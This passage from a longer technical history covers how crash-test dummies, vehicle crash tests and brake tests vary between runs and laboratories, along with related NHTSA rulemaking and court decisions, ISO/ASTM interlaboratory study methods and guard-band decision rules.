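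Each dummy's readings were therefore much closer to each other than to the other dummy's readings. The combined CV implies that the two dummies' averages differed by about 10%, as if one averaged 95 and the other 105. A laboratory that owned only one of them would have seen excellent repeatability and had no reason to suspect a problem. In the shoulder test, by contrast, one dummy's own readings were inconsistent. The CVs were 2.7% and 9.3% for the separate dummies and 6.9% for both together.

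A high CV can also mislead, because dividing by a small mean makes ordinary scatter look large. Rhule (2024), in *WorldSID-50M Repeatability and Reproducibility of Qualification Tests*, reported an example from a newer side-impact dummy. When an impactor struck its chest through the arm, acceleration at one point on the spine averaged 34.8 g, with a standard deviation of 1.39 g and a CV of 4.0%. In a gentler test with the arm out of the way, the average fell to 15.2 g and the standard deviation to 1.05 g, but the CV rose to 6.9%. NHTSA decided to assess this reading only in the test with the arm.

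A very low CV also needs checking, because it can mean that a rib is hitting its mechanical stop. To avoid this, Rhule and colleagues recommended testing a rib with a 50-millimetre deflection limit at about 40 millimetres. One of the ES-2re dummies had a CV of 0.0% for its lowest rib, which indicates good repeatability only if the rib had not reached its stop.

### Differences between dummies and between laboratories

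Reproducibility can be poor because the dummies or the laboratories differ. Recent NHTSA studies have tried to separate these causes. For the THOR-50M, Hagedorn and colleagues generally tested three dummies or sets of parts at the agency's research centre in Ohio, then had two outside laboratories test one of them. NHTSA's *THOR-05F Repeatability and Reproducibility of Qualification Tests* (2025) describes a similar study with three outside laboratories. Both studies covered 15 types of test, usually with five repeats. The table gives some of the best and worst results.

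| Dummy and reading | Average CV for repeats of the same test | CV across dummies | CV across laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|
| THOR-50M, force of head impact | 0.7% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| THOR-50M, shin force in heel impact | 0.9% | 6.4% | 2.6% |
| THOR-50M, neck force when bending backward | 2.4% | 3.7% | 12.2% |
| THOR-05F, force of face impact | 3.6% | 9.5% | 5.8% |
| THOR-05F, head rotation when neck bends sideways | 1.2% | 3.4% | 10.6% |

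In the heel test, results varied mainly from leg to leg. Three lower legs at the Ohio centre averaged about 2,850, 3,090 and 3,320 newtons, although each gave very consistent readings. Hagedorn and colleagues suggested that a laboratory with a leg that failed the test might have to replace the moulded shoe or a flexible part in the shin.

The THOR-05F's face had a similar problem. Each dummy had its own honeycomb insert behind the face. Two of the inserts gave average forces of more than 6,200 newtons, but the third averaged 5,224, and four of its five readings were below the minimum that NHTSA then set.

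The variation in the two neck results with CVs above 10% appears to come from the laboratories. Hagedorn and colleagues advised laboratories to experiment with the honeycomb that stops the pendulum until the neck receives the right jolt. For the THOR-05F's sideways neck test, NHTSA suspected differences in set-up and recommended monitoring them. It still used the data to set the permitted range because the CV across dummies was below 10%. That is a weak reason, because similar results from different dummies at one laboratory do not show that different laboratories can get similar results.

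A laboratory's repeatability was a poor guide to whether other laboratories would get the same result, even when every result passed. TRC struck the head of one THOR-05F five times and measured forces between 4,989 and 4,998 newtons, a CV of 0.1%. Calspan, another testing company, measured between 5,137 and 5,240 newtons with the same dummy. The Ohio centre's average was 4,845 newtons, and all of these readings passed.

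Rhule's WorldSID study had a more complete design. All three dummies went to all four laboratories, and each laboratory ran every test five times on each dummy, giving about 60 results for most measurements. Rhule described the three outside laboratories as independent, although one of them, Humanetics, had made the dummies.

Most coefficients of variation (CVs) were below 5%, but the CV for the force at the front of the pelvis was 7.1% across all three dummies. For each dummy alone it was between 2.5% and 4.0%, even with results from four laboratories combined. One dummy averaged 1.50 kilonewtons and another 1.29, so most of the variation was between dummies. NHTSA's engineers looked for the cause but could not find it. The agency was considering this force as a measure of injury, so it kept the measurement and set limits of 1.25 to 1.53 kilonewtons, which only just included the average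 for the highest-reading dummy.

Some differences were harder to explain. The Ohio centre recorded an average shoulder-rib movement of 39.4 millimetres from one WorldSID, while MGA, another of the laboratories, later recorded 36.4 millimetres from the same dummy. MGA's set-up may have differed, or the dummy, which Humanetics had tested in the meantime, may have changed.

### When the instrument changes

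Dummies are unusual measuring instruments because a test can alter them. The foam in the THOR-50M's face gave higher readings with almost every successive impact. Hagedorn and colleagues advised that foam with too low a reading may only need another test to qualify, but that the laboratory may have to replace foam with too high a reading.

In both THOR studies, the laboratories did not adjust their set-up when a first reading looked too high or too low, partly because the targets did not exist yet. A laboratory doing routine work can adjust its equipment within the permitted tolerances, replace parts and try again, so NHTSA expects fewer failures in practice than in the studies. But a dummy that passes on the fourth attempt provides weaker evidence than one that passes on the first, and a manufacturer disputing a crash result would have good reason to ask for records of every attempt.

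Design changes can also make earlier results out of date. The WorldSID study was NHTSA's second in about two years. In the first, engineers had split the pad over the ribs because the original one-piece pad kept tearing. The split pad did not tear, but it no longer linked the movement of neighbouring ribs. NHTSA went back to a one-piece pad and changed the face of the impactor instead. Engineers also moved some of the lights that sensors use to track the ribs, because one rib could block the light from the next, and the agency then repeated the tests.

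NHTSA will probably have to repeat some of them again. Humanetics told the agency that one of the main materials in the pelvis had become obsolete and that it would use a new material. Rhule expected that the agency would need to reassess the pelvis and its limits. A court can hold a manufacturer to a fixed specification only while someone can still make the parts, so NHTSA sometimes has to choose between amending the specification and losing the dummy.

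### Whether the dummy responds like a person

Biofidelity is how closely a dummy's response to an impact matches a human body's. To assess it, researchers strike cadavers and use the recorded responses to define a range for human bodies. They then strike the dummy in the same way and compare its response with that range.

For years, NHTSA judged by eye how well a dummy's responses fitted these ranges. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) had a scoring system, but Rhule and colleagues objected that it still relied on people to judge the fit and that its weights came from a poll of ISO members. They preferred a system that two of them had helped to develop in 2002. Its score measures how far the dummy's response differs from the human one over the course of the impact, so a lower score is better. It gives more weight to tests that resemble the dummy's intended use and draw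 on many human subjects.

For responses on the outside of the body, the ES-2re scored 2.6 overall, against 3.8 for the SID-HIII, a side-impact dummy already in Part 572. Lower scores mean a more lifelike response. The ES-2re's chest was much more lifelike (2.9 against 6.1), but its head and neck were considerably less so (3.7 against 1.0). A dummy with a better overall score can therefore be less suitable for studying a particular injury.

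Part 572 does not require a specific level of biofidelity, though NHTSA considers it when deciding whether to adopt a dummy. Scheduled tests can miss a serious fault. The ES-2, an earlier version of the ES-2re, had a back plate that carried sideways force in a way a human back does not. Engineers discovered this only after extensive crash tests in several vehicles.

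## Identical cars, different readings, and who bears the difference (1978 to 1998)

A laboratory can crash two cars of the same model, each carrying a qualified dummy with calibrated sensors, and get quite different readings. The floor may buckle in different places, or the dummy's head may hit the steering wheel in one crash and miss it in the other. NHTSA measured the combined effect of such differences in the early 1980s. By then judges had already begun to decide how much of the uncertainty a manufacturer had to accept and how much the agency had to remove.

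### The Citation programme

NHTSA's New Car Assessment Program began crashing cars for the 1979 model year so that buyers could compare them. It generally tested only one car of each model. *Results, Analysis and Conclusions of NHTSA's 35 MPH Frontal Crash Test Repeatability* (Machey and Gauthier, 1984) reports that concern over these single results led the agency to test one model repeatedly. The agency chose 1982 Chevrolet Citations built consecutively on the same production line and divided them among Calspan in Buffalo, Dynamic Science in Phoenix and the Transportation Research Center in Ohio. Each site crashed at least four cars head-on into a barrier at 35 miles per hour.

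Machey and Gauthier count 14 crashes, but GAO's *Highway Safety* (1995), a report by Congress's audit agency, counts 12. So does *Repeatability of Frontal Offset Crash Tests*, an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety paper by Meyerson, Zuby and Lund. Four crashes at each of three sites make 12, so the later accounts probably leave out two extra crashes.

The most striking differences were in the head injury criterion (HIC), a number computed from the acceleration of the dummy's head:

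HIC = (average acceleration in g)^2.5 × duration in seconds

Engineers calculate HIC over the stretch of the crash, up to 36 milliseconds long, that gives the highest value. An average of 60 g for 36 milliseconds gives about 1,000, the most that the federal standard for frontal crashes then allowed. GAO equates that score with a one-in-six chance of a serious skull injury. Because of the exponent, differences in acceleration produce proportionally larger differences in HIC. A 5% rise in the average, to 63 g, raises HIC by 13%.

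The driver's HIC in the Citations ranged from 522 to 954, and the passenger's from 542 to 793. One site consistently recorded the highest values and another the lowest, and the same two sites had the highest and lowest chest accelerations. The highest driver's HIC was 83% above the lowest, but if the blows to the head lasted equally long, the average head acceleration was only about 27% higher.

According to Meyerson and colleagues, the calibration results for the dummies' heads did not match the pattern of high and low scores. Slight differences in procedure between the sites did not explain the pattern either. What happened inside the cars seems to have mattered more. The Citation had no airbags, and the steering column moved by different amounts from crash to crash, so the driver's head struck different parts of the wheel's rim and in two crashes missed the wheel. On the passenger's side,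 the buckling floor sometimes pushed the right knee up into the head.

A statistical analysis found no significant link between how a car deformed and its dummies' readings. With about a dozen crashes and so many possible causes, a link would have been hard to detect. The consistent ranking of the laboratories suggests that they contributed to the differences in readings, but nobody could say how much, or which laboratory's readings were most accurate.

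GAO put the mean HIC at 685 (and the lowest at 495, not 522). It calculated that, given this scatter, no single score between 781 and 1,219 differs significantly from 1,000. If GAO used the usual 95% confidence level, the standard deviation was about 112 and the coefficient of variation (CV) about 16%. NHTSA regards a CV above 10% as unacceptable in a dummy's qualification tests, although the Citation figure also includes differences between cars and sites. GAO used the same margin of 219 points to compare one car's score with another's. That margin is too small because both scores vary, so two single scores would have to differ by about 310 for the difference to be significant.

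Like the Citation, the Volvo 760 GLE gave widely varying results. When Volvo crashed seven of the 1983 cars, it recorded HICs from 697 to 1,004, on both sides of 1,000.

These results came from a consumer rating test, which a car could not legally fail. The frontal compliance test ran at 30 miles per hour and the rating test at 35, which gave the crash 36% more energy. The rating test also used every belt in the car, while the compliance test relied on passive restraints alone. GAO looked for repeated compliance tests of the same model but did not find enough to analyse. The Citation results therefore cannot show how often a second compliance test would have reversed the result of the first, but they do show that HIC varied even with a specified dummy and nearly identical cars.

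The problem persisted a decade later. In December 1993 NHTSA began converting head and chest readings into ratings of one to five stars. GAO compared these ratings with ones it calculated from the manufacturers' own versions of the test, for models from 1991 to 1994. For the driver's seat, the two ratings matched for 65 of 119 models. Three models that earned one star in NHTSA's test would have earned four in the manufacturer's. The manufacturers' tests gave a higher rating for 30 models and a lower one for 24, so manufacturers' bias toward their own cars was not the main cause of the disagreement.

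Other crash tests varied less, at least for the head. A German government institute drove three Volkswagen Golfs into a deformable barrier that covered 40% of the car's width. The CVs were between 2% and 8% for head and chest readings, but as high as 108% for leg readings. Meyerson and colleagues compared pairs of tests of the same model and found very similar HICs, but a structural rail in an Infiniti Q45 buckled in one crash, while in the other it stayed straight and pushed back into the footwell. A regulator therefore cannot assume that a repeatability figure for one measurement in one test applies to another.

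### Truck brakes and the test road

In July 1971 Ford's lawyer asked NHTSA how it would treat conflicting results caused by slightly different dummies (Hartman, 1971, *FMVSS Interpretation*). Part 572 made disputes over dummies less likely, but the same question arises for anything else that can vary in a test, including the road.

Standard 121 covered trucks, buses and trailers with air brakes. A truck travelling at 60 miles per hour had to stop within a set distance without leaving a 12-foot lane or locking its wheels for more than a moment. The agency proposed a limit of 217 feet in 1970, then relaxed it in steps to 293 feet by 1976, largely because production trucks performed less consistently than it had expected. General Motors reported that stopping distances for similar trucks could differ by as much as 20% because of uncontrolled differences in their brake parts.

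Manufacturers responded by designing trucks to stop well short of the limit, leaving a *compliance margin* to protect themselves from a failed test. If one truck needs 20% more distance than its twin, the twin must stop in about 244 feet for both to stop within 293. To get such margins, manufacturers fitted powerful front brakes, and the agency accepted that these could make a truck pull to one side or steer badly.

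Most manufacturers also needed antilock devices, which release the brake briefly when a wheel begins to lock. Paccar, the builder of Kenworth and Peterbilt trucks, challenged the standard together with associations of truck operators and truck-body builders. Judge Ely (1978) wrote the decision in *Paccar, Inc. v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* for the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states.

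The court struck down the requirement for stopping distances from 60 miles per hour because the antilock equipment was unreliable, not because the test was. A freight company had found that 65% of the antilock devices malfunctioned on the trailers it checked, and General Motors found 59% in a spot check. When a device failed, the stronger front brakes could leave the driver worse off than in an older truck. NHTSA admitted that it had done no compliance testing in the year after the standard took effect. Ely held that NHTSA needed better evidence that these trucks were safe in use before it could enforce a requirement that depended on antilock.

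He dealt with the test road separately. The standard described the road by its *skid number*, a measure of friction between tyre and surface, which the agency set at 75 for dry roads and 30 for wet ones. Nobody disputed that the original formula contained a mathematical error, or that it assumed a tyre that was no longer in production. The manufacturers complained more broadly that a road's skid number changes over time and with use.

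Ely found that the test met the 1972 definition of an objective test. Two laboratories whose surfaces had exactly the same friction would get the same result, and the difficulty of keeping a surface at 75 did not make the number subjective. But the Safety Act also requires a standard to be practicable, and this one was not. A manufacturer could not be sure that its road matched the agency's, so it would have to test on a more slippery surface than the rules called for.

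NHTSA answered that it already allowed for this by testing on a surface of about 85, which has more grip. Ely replied that "informal assurances are not enough" and that manufacturers were entitled to criteria they could "rely upon with certainty". He said much the same about the time between tests, how long the wheels could lock and how sharply the test road could curve. In 1972, the Sixth Circuit had rejected a similar promise about dummies.

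A regulation can state who gets the benefit when road friction varies, even though it cannot make the friction certain. The agency's use of a surface of 85 was a sensible way to settle this. Its weakness was that a later head of the agency could have dropped it without changing the standard.

Ely was also concerned about small companies that turn a bare chassis into a dump truck or cement truck. They could not afford to road-test every vehicle, since a test cost between $2,000 and $4,000 and the country had only four suitable tracks. The agency suggested that calculations or group testing might be enough to show due care. Ely held that the agency had to propose an alternative it would formally accept.

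### The 1995 brake rule

NHTSA did not restore the stopping distances until March 1995, almost 17 years later. By then it was also ready to require antilock brakes, in a companion rule. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Stopping Distance Requirements* (1995) replaced the single limit of 293 feet with four:

- 280 feet for buses
- 310 feet for loaded single-unit trucks
- 335 feet for unloaded single-unit trucks, and for tractors without a trailer
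- 355 feet for loaded tractors pulling a trailer with no working brakes of its own.

NHTSA now defined the road by its *peak friction coefficient*, the greatest braking force a tyre can get from the surface divided by the load on the tyre. It chose 0.9, which is typical of dry concrete. The carmakers' association had measured one surface about twice a month for half a year and found that its coefficient varied between 0.85 and 0.95. This time the agency had evidence of how such variation affected stopping distance, from a round-robin study in which a joint government and industry task force tested three vehicles on six surfaces with coefficients from 0.89 to 0.94. Average stopping distances deviated by only 5 feet, less than 2% of the shortest limit. NHTSA concluded that any variation in stopping distance was more likely to come from the vehicle than from the road.

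The manufacturers wanted a coefficient of 1.0. They argued that most real test tracks have more grip than 0.9 and that keeping a surface just below that value would be expensive. The agency refused because it would then have to run its own tests on a surface above 1.0, which is hard to find. This reasoning implies that it still intended to test on a surface with more grip than the standard specified, which would favor manufacturers. It also refused a request for a tolerance of 0.1 either side of 0.9, saying that the standard should state one specific condition.

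NHTSA settled some of the other details that Ely had found too vague. At speeds above 20 miles per hour, for example, some wheels could lock for any length of time, but the others for no more than a second at a time. The agency also lowered the proposed starting temperature for the brakes, because test results varied less at 150 to 200 degrees Fahrenheit than at higher temperatures.

The manufacturers still had to allow for variation between vehicles. Lucas, a brake supplier, objected that vehicles in NHTSA's own tests had not beaten the 280-foot limit by the 10% margin it considered acceptable, and that some would need larger front brakes. NHTSA kept the limit, expecting that only a few vehicles would need changes and that antilock brakes would help many of those.

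### Due care in Standard 208

Standard 208 dealt with variation by changing what counted as a violation. NHTSA had cancelled its passive-restraint requirement in 1981, and two years later the Supreme Court held that the agency had not justified doing so. The Department of Transportation's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard; Occupant Crash Protection* (1984) brought the requirement back in stages, beginning with 10% of cars built after 1 September 1986. The department took up repeatability first among the test-procedure issues, before the adequacy of the dummy and the crash speed.

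The main concession to manufacturers was a *due care provision*, which came from that rulemaking and entered the standard in March 1986. Under it, a car did not count as violating the standard if the manufacturer could show that it had taken due care and had no reason to know that the car did not comply. NHTSA explained that the test was complex, and that a manufacturer that had designed its cars in good faith and controlled their quality needed assurance that one apparent failure would not lead to a recall.

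The Safety Act's defence of reasonable care covered only fines, but the provision in Standard 208 could spare a company the recall as well. Suppose a company's own crashes of a model average a HIC of 700, and the agency's single crash gives 1,020. If the provision spared the company a recall and the agency's reading had revealed a real fault, nobody would have to fix the owners' cars.

By the late 1990s the agency had come to dislike the provision. In *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection* (1999), a proposal for new airbag tests, NHTSA pointed out that no other safety standard had a similar one. It objected that a standard is supposed to be objective, while whether a company took enough care is partly a matter of judgment. It also saw no practical need for the provision, saying it had consistently declined to demand large recalls over an isolated failure when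 other units had passed and nothing suggested poor quality control.

The objection about judgment is strong, since the 1972 ruling was meant to keep such judgments out of compliance decisions. The argument from past practice is weaker, because it gives manufacturers another informal assurance of the kind Ely had found inadequate. NHTSA proposed to keep the provision for the new crash tests anyway, because manufacturers would have to meet many new requirements in a short time. The agency did not extend the provision to tests without a crash, where the dummy's movement and the car's deformation could not cause variation.

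Besides relying on the provision, manufacturers left themselves a margin. GAO found that the results of 145 compliance tests between 1987 and 1992 tended to cluster far below the limits. Industry representatives told GAO that they tried to design cars that would meet the limits for a 30-mile-per-hour crash even in the rating test at 35. Variation between tests may explain why. If HIC varied as much in compliance tests as it did for the Citation and followed a bell curve, a design that averaged 950 would exceed 1,000 in about one test in three, while a design that averaged 780 would exceed it in about one in 40.

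### Chrysler and the missing position

A margin protects a manufacturer only if the manufacturer knows which test its product has to pass. Chrysler and NHTSA had a dispute over this in 1995, after a seat-belt test of a Chrysler Cirrus.

Standard 210 sets the strength of the anchorages that hold seat belts to the car. The laboratory fastens the belt around an L-shaped metal block that stands in for a human pelvis and pulls, increasing the force to 3,000 pounds over 30 seconds and holding it there for 10. The standard did not specify where on the seat the block should be.

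Chrysler tested its designs for the 1995 Cirrus and Dodge Stratus in November 1993 with the block against the seat back, and they passed. In July 1995 NHTSA's contractor, General Testing Laboratories, tested a Cirrus with the block some distance forward to keep the belt's webbing and buckles from breaking. The standard would have allowed it to replace the webbing with wire rope instead. An anchorage in the back seat failed after about 24 seconds, at 2,829 pounds.

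Chrysler repeated the test in August with the block forward, and the anchorages failed again, so it did not dispute the laboratory's result. It argued that it had passed using a permitted procedure, and that a different result under another procedure did not matter. It refused to recall the roughly 91,000 cars.

Kenneth Weinstein, a lawyer at NHTSA, set out the agency's case in a letter to Chrysler, *Compliance of MY 1995 Cirrus/Stratus with Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard* (Weinstein, 1995). He agreed that neither the standard nor the laboratory instructions fixed the block's position, but argued that this counted against Chrysler. The agency had announced in 1991 that when a standard leaves a test condition open, the product is presumed to have to pass at every setting, unless the standard's wording or purpose suggests otherwise. An anchorage has to hold in a real crash, and nobody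 can choose the belt's adjustment in advance. Weinstein added that no real occupant could sit where Chrysler had put the block, while the contractor's position roughly matched the way a belt fits a small woman.

He also argued that the test was objective under the 1972 definition. It gave the same result when Chrysler repeated it, it was rational, and the outcome did not depend on anyone's opinion.

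There are good reasons for the agency's presumption. If a manufacturer could choose any setting the standard left open, it could pick the easiest one, and a car might pass without protecting many of its occupants. Weinstein was also right that the failure was reproducible, but Chrysler could reproduce it only after learning what the contractor had done, and it had certified the cars before then. Even the agency's own test reports did not give the block's distance from the seat, so staff had to work it out from photographs and film. For the July test, they knew only the block's position after the car's floor had bent.

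After a public hearing, NHTSA ordered a recall in June 1996 and sued to enforce it. The agency had explained the standard in several ways, so the district judge first had to establish what it thought the standard meant. He settled on a range of positions between 2 and 6.5 inches from the seat back, which would extend the belt to fit anyone from an average six-year-old to a very large man, as Standard 208 required. He found that a careful manufacturer could not have known of this interpretation, so Chrysler had not broken the Act's rules on manufacture and certification. He still ordered the recall because, in his view, a recall did not require notice of the interpretation.

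Chrysler appealed, represented by John Roberts, the future Chief Justice. In October 1998 the federal appeals court in Washington reversed the order. In *United States of America v. Chrysler Corporation*, Chief Judge Edwards (1998) based the decision on *fair notice*, the principle that the government cannot take someone's property for breaking a rule they had no fair chance to understand. The agency argued that the principle applied only to punishments and that a recall was not one. Edwards answered that a recall costs a company a great deal of money, as a fine does. He also saw no real difference between violating a regulation and failing to comply with it.

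That left the question of whether Chrysler had received notice. Edwards found several reasons to think it had not:

- The 1991 announcement did not mention the block, and it was too general to send a manufacturer to another standard for the answer.
- NHTSA's own drawing of a typical test showed the block against the seat back.
- The rules let a laboratory replace buckles that might break. That risk arose with the block against the seat back, which suggested that the position was allowed.
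- The contractor's test did not fully meet the agency's interpretation either. The belt was extended to a permitted length, but the block was not at the corresponding height and angle.

Edwards concluded that Chrysler might have satisfied the agency "with the exercise of extraordinary intuition or with the aid of a psychic".

The evidence about past tests was less clear. Edwards relied on the district judge's finding that NHTSA had itself tested with the block against the seat back, but Weinstein had reported that staff could make out the block's position in 21 earlier tests, and it was flush with the seat in only one. The drawing is better evidence for Chrysler because it showed manufacturers what the agency considered typical.

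The court held that NHTSA had to put the range of positions into Standard 210, or at least refer to it there, before enforcing it. It did not reject the idea that a product may have to pass at every setting. The decision covered only failure to meet a standard. NHTSA can also order a recall for a safety defect, but it had never claimed that these cars had one. Chrysler had already begun the recall because the appeals court had earlier refused to suspend the order. The ruling freed it from repairing the remaining cars.

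## Measuring agreement between laboratories (1979 to 2025)

Two laboratories that follow the same standard will rarely record exactly the same number, even when the standard fixes every position and setting. Before treating a difference as a sign of error, a regulator or manufacturer needs to know how large a difference is normal for that test. A round-robin study can provide that figure.

The usual instructions for running an interlaboratory study come from two standards organisations. ASTM, an American body, issued its practice E691 in 1979, and ISO followed two years later with ISO 5725. According to ISO's *Precision of test methods* (1981), 29 national standards bodies approved the text and the United States' national body objected on technical grounds. The two methods are still similar, and the basic experiment has changed little since. ISO's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement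 methods and results* (2019) added guidance on how many laboratories to recruit and allowed newer statistical techniques. The ISO edition of December 2025 mainly corrected typing errors, subscripts and references.

### Running the study

A round robin starts with a written method. ISO's 1981 text calls for a document that explains the test in full detail, including how to obtain and prepare the specimens. Every laboratory follows the same document, and the resulting figures apply only to tests run that way. ASTM also recommends a ruggedness test beforehand, in which a laboratory varies the conditions slightly to find out which ones it must control.

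Under ISO's procedure, a panel of experts plans the study with a statistician's help. An executive officer at one laboratory prepares the samples, sends them out and keeps some in reserve. At each participating laboratory, a supervisor, who takes no part in the testing, hands the samples to an operator typical of the people who normally run the test. The operator receives instructions about dates and the order of the tests, but these must not add anything to the written method.

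That restriction matters because extra coaching could hide gaps in the document. If the laboratories still report very different results, ISO advises the panel to consider whether the method is detailed enough. If SAE had organised such a study with J963 dummies from several builders, the loosely specified neck would probably have produced a large disagreement in the results.

The laboratories also need matched items. A technician can stir a liquid or a fine powder until all the samples are alike, but not metal, rubber or cars. If the test also destroys the item, the final figures combine differences between items with errors in the test, and the two cannot be separated. ISO points out that users may want figures that include both. A regulator who tests ordinary products from a shop will meet the same variation between units. Items that survive the test can travel from one laboratory to the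 next, as the dummies in NHTSA's WorldSID study did, although they may be lost or damaged on the way.

Each laboratory repeats the test within a short time, using the same operator and equipment. ISO's 1981 text normally recommends two results per laboratory. It calls for at least eight laboratories, and preferably 15 or more if the study covers only one level of the property, such as one strength of concrete. NHTSA's dummy studies used only three or four. Ideally, the panel would choose laboratories at random from all those likely to use the method, because volunteers may not be typical.

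Both methods were designed for numerical results. ISO's 2019 edition covers only measurements on a continuous scale. ASTM allows yes-or-no outcomes if the laboratory scores each as 1 or 0 and reports the average of several. Language-model evaluators calculate an attack success rate the same way.

### A worked example

Suppose four laboratories each crash three cars of the same model and record the peak deceleration of the dummy's chest. The legal limit is 60 g. These readings are invented:

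| Laboratory | Readings (g) | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50, 52, 54 | 52 | 4 |
| B | 54, 56, 58 | 56 | 4 |
| C | 46, 48, 50 | 48 | 4 |
| D | 52, 54, 56 | 54 | 4 |

ISO treats each reading as the sum of three parts:

reading = general average + laboratory's deviation + random error

A laboratory's deviation stays the same when it repeats the test, but the random error changes each time. The calculation estimates how much the deviation varies between laboratories and how much the random error varies between repeated tests.

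To calculate the repeatability variance, the statistician first finds each laboratory's variance by squaring the differences between its readings and their average, adding the squares and dividing by one less than the number of readings. Laboratory A's variance is (4 + 0 + 4) ÷ 2 = 4. The repeatability variance is the average of the four laboratories' variances, which is also 4. Its square root, the repeatability standard deviation, is 2.0 g.

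**Between-laboratory variance.** The laboratory averages are 52, 56, 48 and 54, and their variance is 11.67. Some of this comes from random error, because three readings are not enough to cancel it out. The statistician therefore subtracts the part that random error would produce by itself:

between-laboratory variance = variance of the averages − (repeatability variance ÷ readings per laboratory)

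Here this is 11.67 − 4 ÷ 3 = 10.33.

**Reproducibility variance.** This is the sum of the other two:

reproducibility variance = between-laboratory variance + repeatability variance

The result is 14.33, and its square root, the reproducibility standard deviation, is about 3.8 g.

The standard deviation of single results can be used to calculate how far apart two of them can normally be. Both results vary, so the standard deviation of their difference is √2 times that of one result. If the readings follow a bell curve, 95% of differences are within 1.96 × √2, or about 2.8, times the standard deviation of one result. Two results from the same laboratory should therefore usually differ by no more than 2.8 × 2.0 = 5.6 g. For two different laboratories, the limit is 2.8 times the reproducibility standard deviation, or about 10.6 g. ISO's 1981 text rounds 1.96 up to 2, which gives a multiplier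 of 2.83 and a slightly wider limit.

A manufacturer might therefore record 52 g and a regulator 61 g even if neither laboratory made a mistake. About 72% of the variance in the example comes from differences between laboratories, which laboratory A cannot detect from its own readings alone.

The 10.6 g limit assumes that the two laboratories are a random pair. ISO warns against relying on such a limit when the same two laboratories are always involved. In its example, one laboratory's measurements of the softening point of pitch were consistently about 4 °C below another's. If a manufacturer always used laboratory C and the regulator always used laboratory B, the regulator's readings would average about 8 g higher. The manufacturer could expect cars that averaged 56 g at C to average about 64 g at B and fail.

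Four laboratories are also too few to estimate the variation between laboratories precisely. The standard deviation of their averages is 3.4 g, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.9 to 12.7 g. If 15 laboratories had produced the same standard deviation, the interval would be about 2.5 to 5.4 g. If a regulator used this study to present 10.6 g as an exact limit, a manufacturer could reasonably object.

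### Checking for outliers

One faulty instrument or misread instruction can distort the figures for the whole study, so the statistician looks for unusual results before calculating them. ASTM and ISO's 2019 edition both use two measures called h and k:

h = (laboratory's average − general average) ÷ standard deviation of the laboratory averages

k = laboratory's own standard deviation ÷ repeatability standard deviation

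A large positive or negative h suggests that a laboratory's readings are unusually high or low, and a large k suggests that they are unusually scattered. In the example, laboratory C has the most extreme h, at −1.3, and every laboratory has a k of 1.

With only four laboratories, h cannot exceed 1.5 in either direction. A laboratory with a very inaccurate average also shifts the general average and inflates the standard deviation, which partly hides its error. This is another reason to recruit more laboratories.

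ISO also uses formal tests, including Cochran's test, which divides the largest laboratory variance by the sum of all the variances. The statistician compares this ratio with a published critical value. In the example, the ratio is 4 ÷ 16 = 0.25, the lowest possible for four laboratories. If laboratory D had read 44, 54 and 64, its average would still be 54, but its variance would be 100 and the ratio would rise to 0.89. To identify laboratories with unusually high or low averages, ISO used Dixon's test in 1981 and now uses Grubbs' tests.

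Deleting an outlier makes the method look more reproducible, which may be misleading. Results from broken equipment are of little use for judging the method, but results from a laboratory that read an ambiguous instruction as others might are among the most useful in the study. ISO has the panel consider what to do about rejected laboratories and whether to improve the written method. A regulator relying on the final figures should disclose which results the statistician removed and why, because a manufacturer's laboratory could get outlying results for the same reason.

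### Who bears the error

If the reproducibility standard deviation is 3.8 g, a car model whose true average is 58 g could easily give a reading of 62 g. Under ISO's 1981 text, a test has not established a true deviation from a specified value if ordinary error could explain the difference. A reading of 58 g leaves similar doubt about whether the model complies. A decision rule sets out in advance how to treat such readings.

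The main international guide to these rules is JCGM 106, by a joint committee of measurement and standards bodies. OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012) reproduces its text. The guide treats every verdict as an inference with some probability of being right. In one of its examples, motor oil must have a viscosity between 12.5 and 16.3 square millimetres per second. A laboratory measures 13.6, with a standard uncertainty (the uncertainty expressed as a standard deviation) of 1.8. The reading is inside the range, but the oil has only a 66% probability of complying.

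A laboratory can demand more confidence by adding a *guard band*, a safety margin between the legal limit and the highest reading it will accept. For 95% confidence with a single upper limit, the margin is 1.645 standard uncertainties. If the standard uncertainty is the reproducibility standard deviation from the crash example, 3.8 g, the guard band is 1.645 × 3.8, or about 6.2 g. The highest acceptable reading is then 60 − 6.2 = 53.8 g.

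A manufacturer can use the same figure as a design target. If a model averages 53.8 g across laboratories, a single test at a randomly chosen laboratory has about a 5% chance of exceeding 60 g. A manufacturer that considered only repeatability would subtract 1.645 × 2.0 g from 60 g and aim for 56.7 g. It would expect to fail one test in 20 but would fail almost one in five at a randomly chosen laboratory.

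Regulators can place the guard band below the limit, omit it, or place it above the limit. JCGM 106 calls these guarded acceptance, simple acceptance and guarded rejection, respectively. The table applies them to two models, a compliant one with a true average of 57 g and a non-compliant one with a true average of 63 g. Each model gets one test at a randomly chosen laboratory.

| Rule | Highest passing reading | Chance that the 57 g model fails | Chance that the 63 g model passes |
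|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded acceptance | 53.8 g | 80% | Under 1% |
| Simple acceptance | 60 g | 21% | 21% |
| Guarded rejection | 66.2 g | Under 1% | 80% |

Under guarded acceptance, measurement error may force manufacturers to redesign or recall cars that comply, while under guarded rejection it may leave the public driving cars that do not. ISO/IEC's *Uncertainty of measurement* (2012), which contains the same guide, calls these the producer's risk and the consumer's risk. With simple acceptance, a car model exactly at the limit has an even chance of passing.

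Statistics cannot settle which risk is worse. ILAC, the international association of accreditation bodies, advises that no single rule suits every kind of test. The British accreditation body's guidance, UKAS's *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2023), requires only that laboratories take uncertainty into account, directly or indirectly. A regulator who must prove a violation before imposing a fine has good reason to choose guarded rejection, while guarded acceptance is easier to justify for a product whose failure could kill people.

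Manufacturers can exploit guarded rejection once they know about it. A company could aim for an average of 60 g, with no safety margin, and still fail only about one test in 20. Lawmakers can compensate by setting a stricter limit, but only if they know which rule the regulator will use. NHTSA's practice of testing truck brakes on a road with extra grip also favoured manufacturers, and as Judge Ely objected, it was not in the standard.

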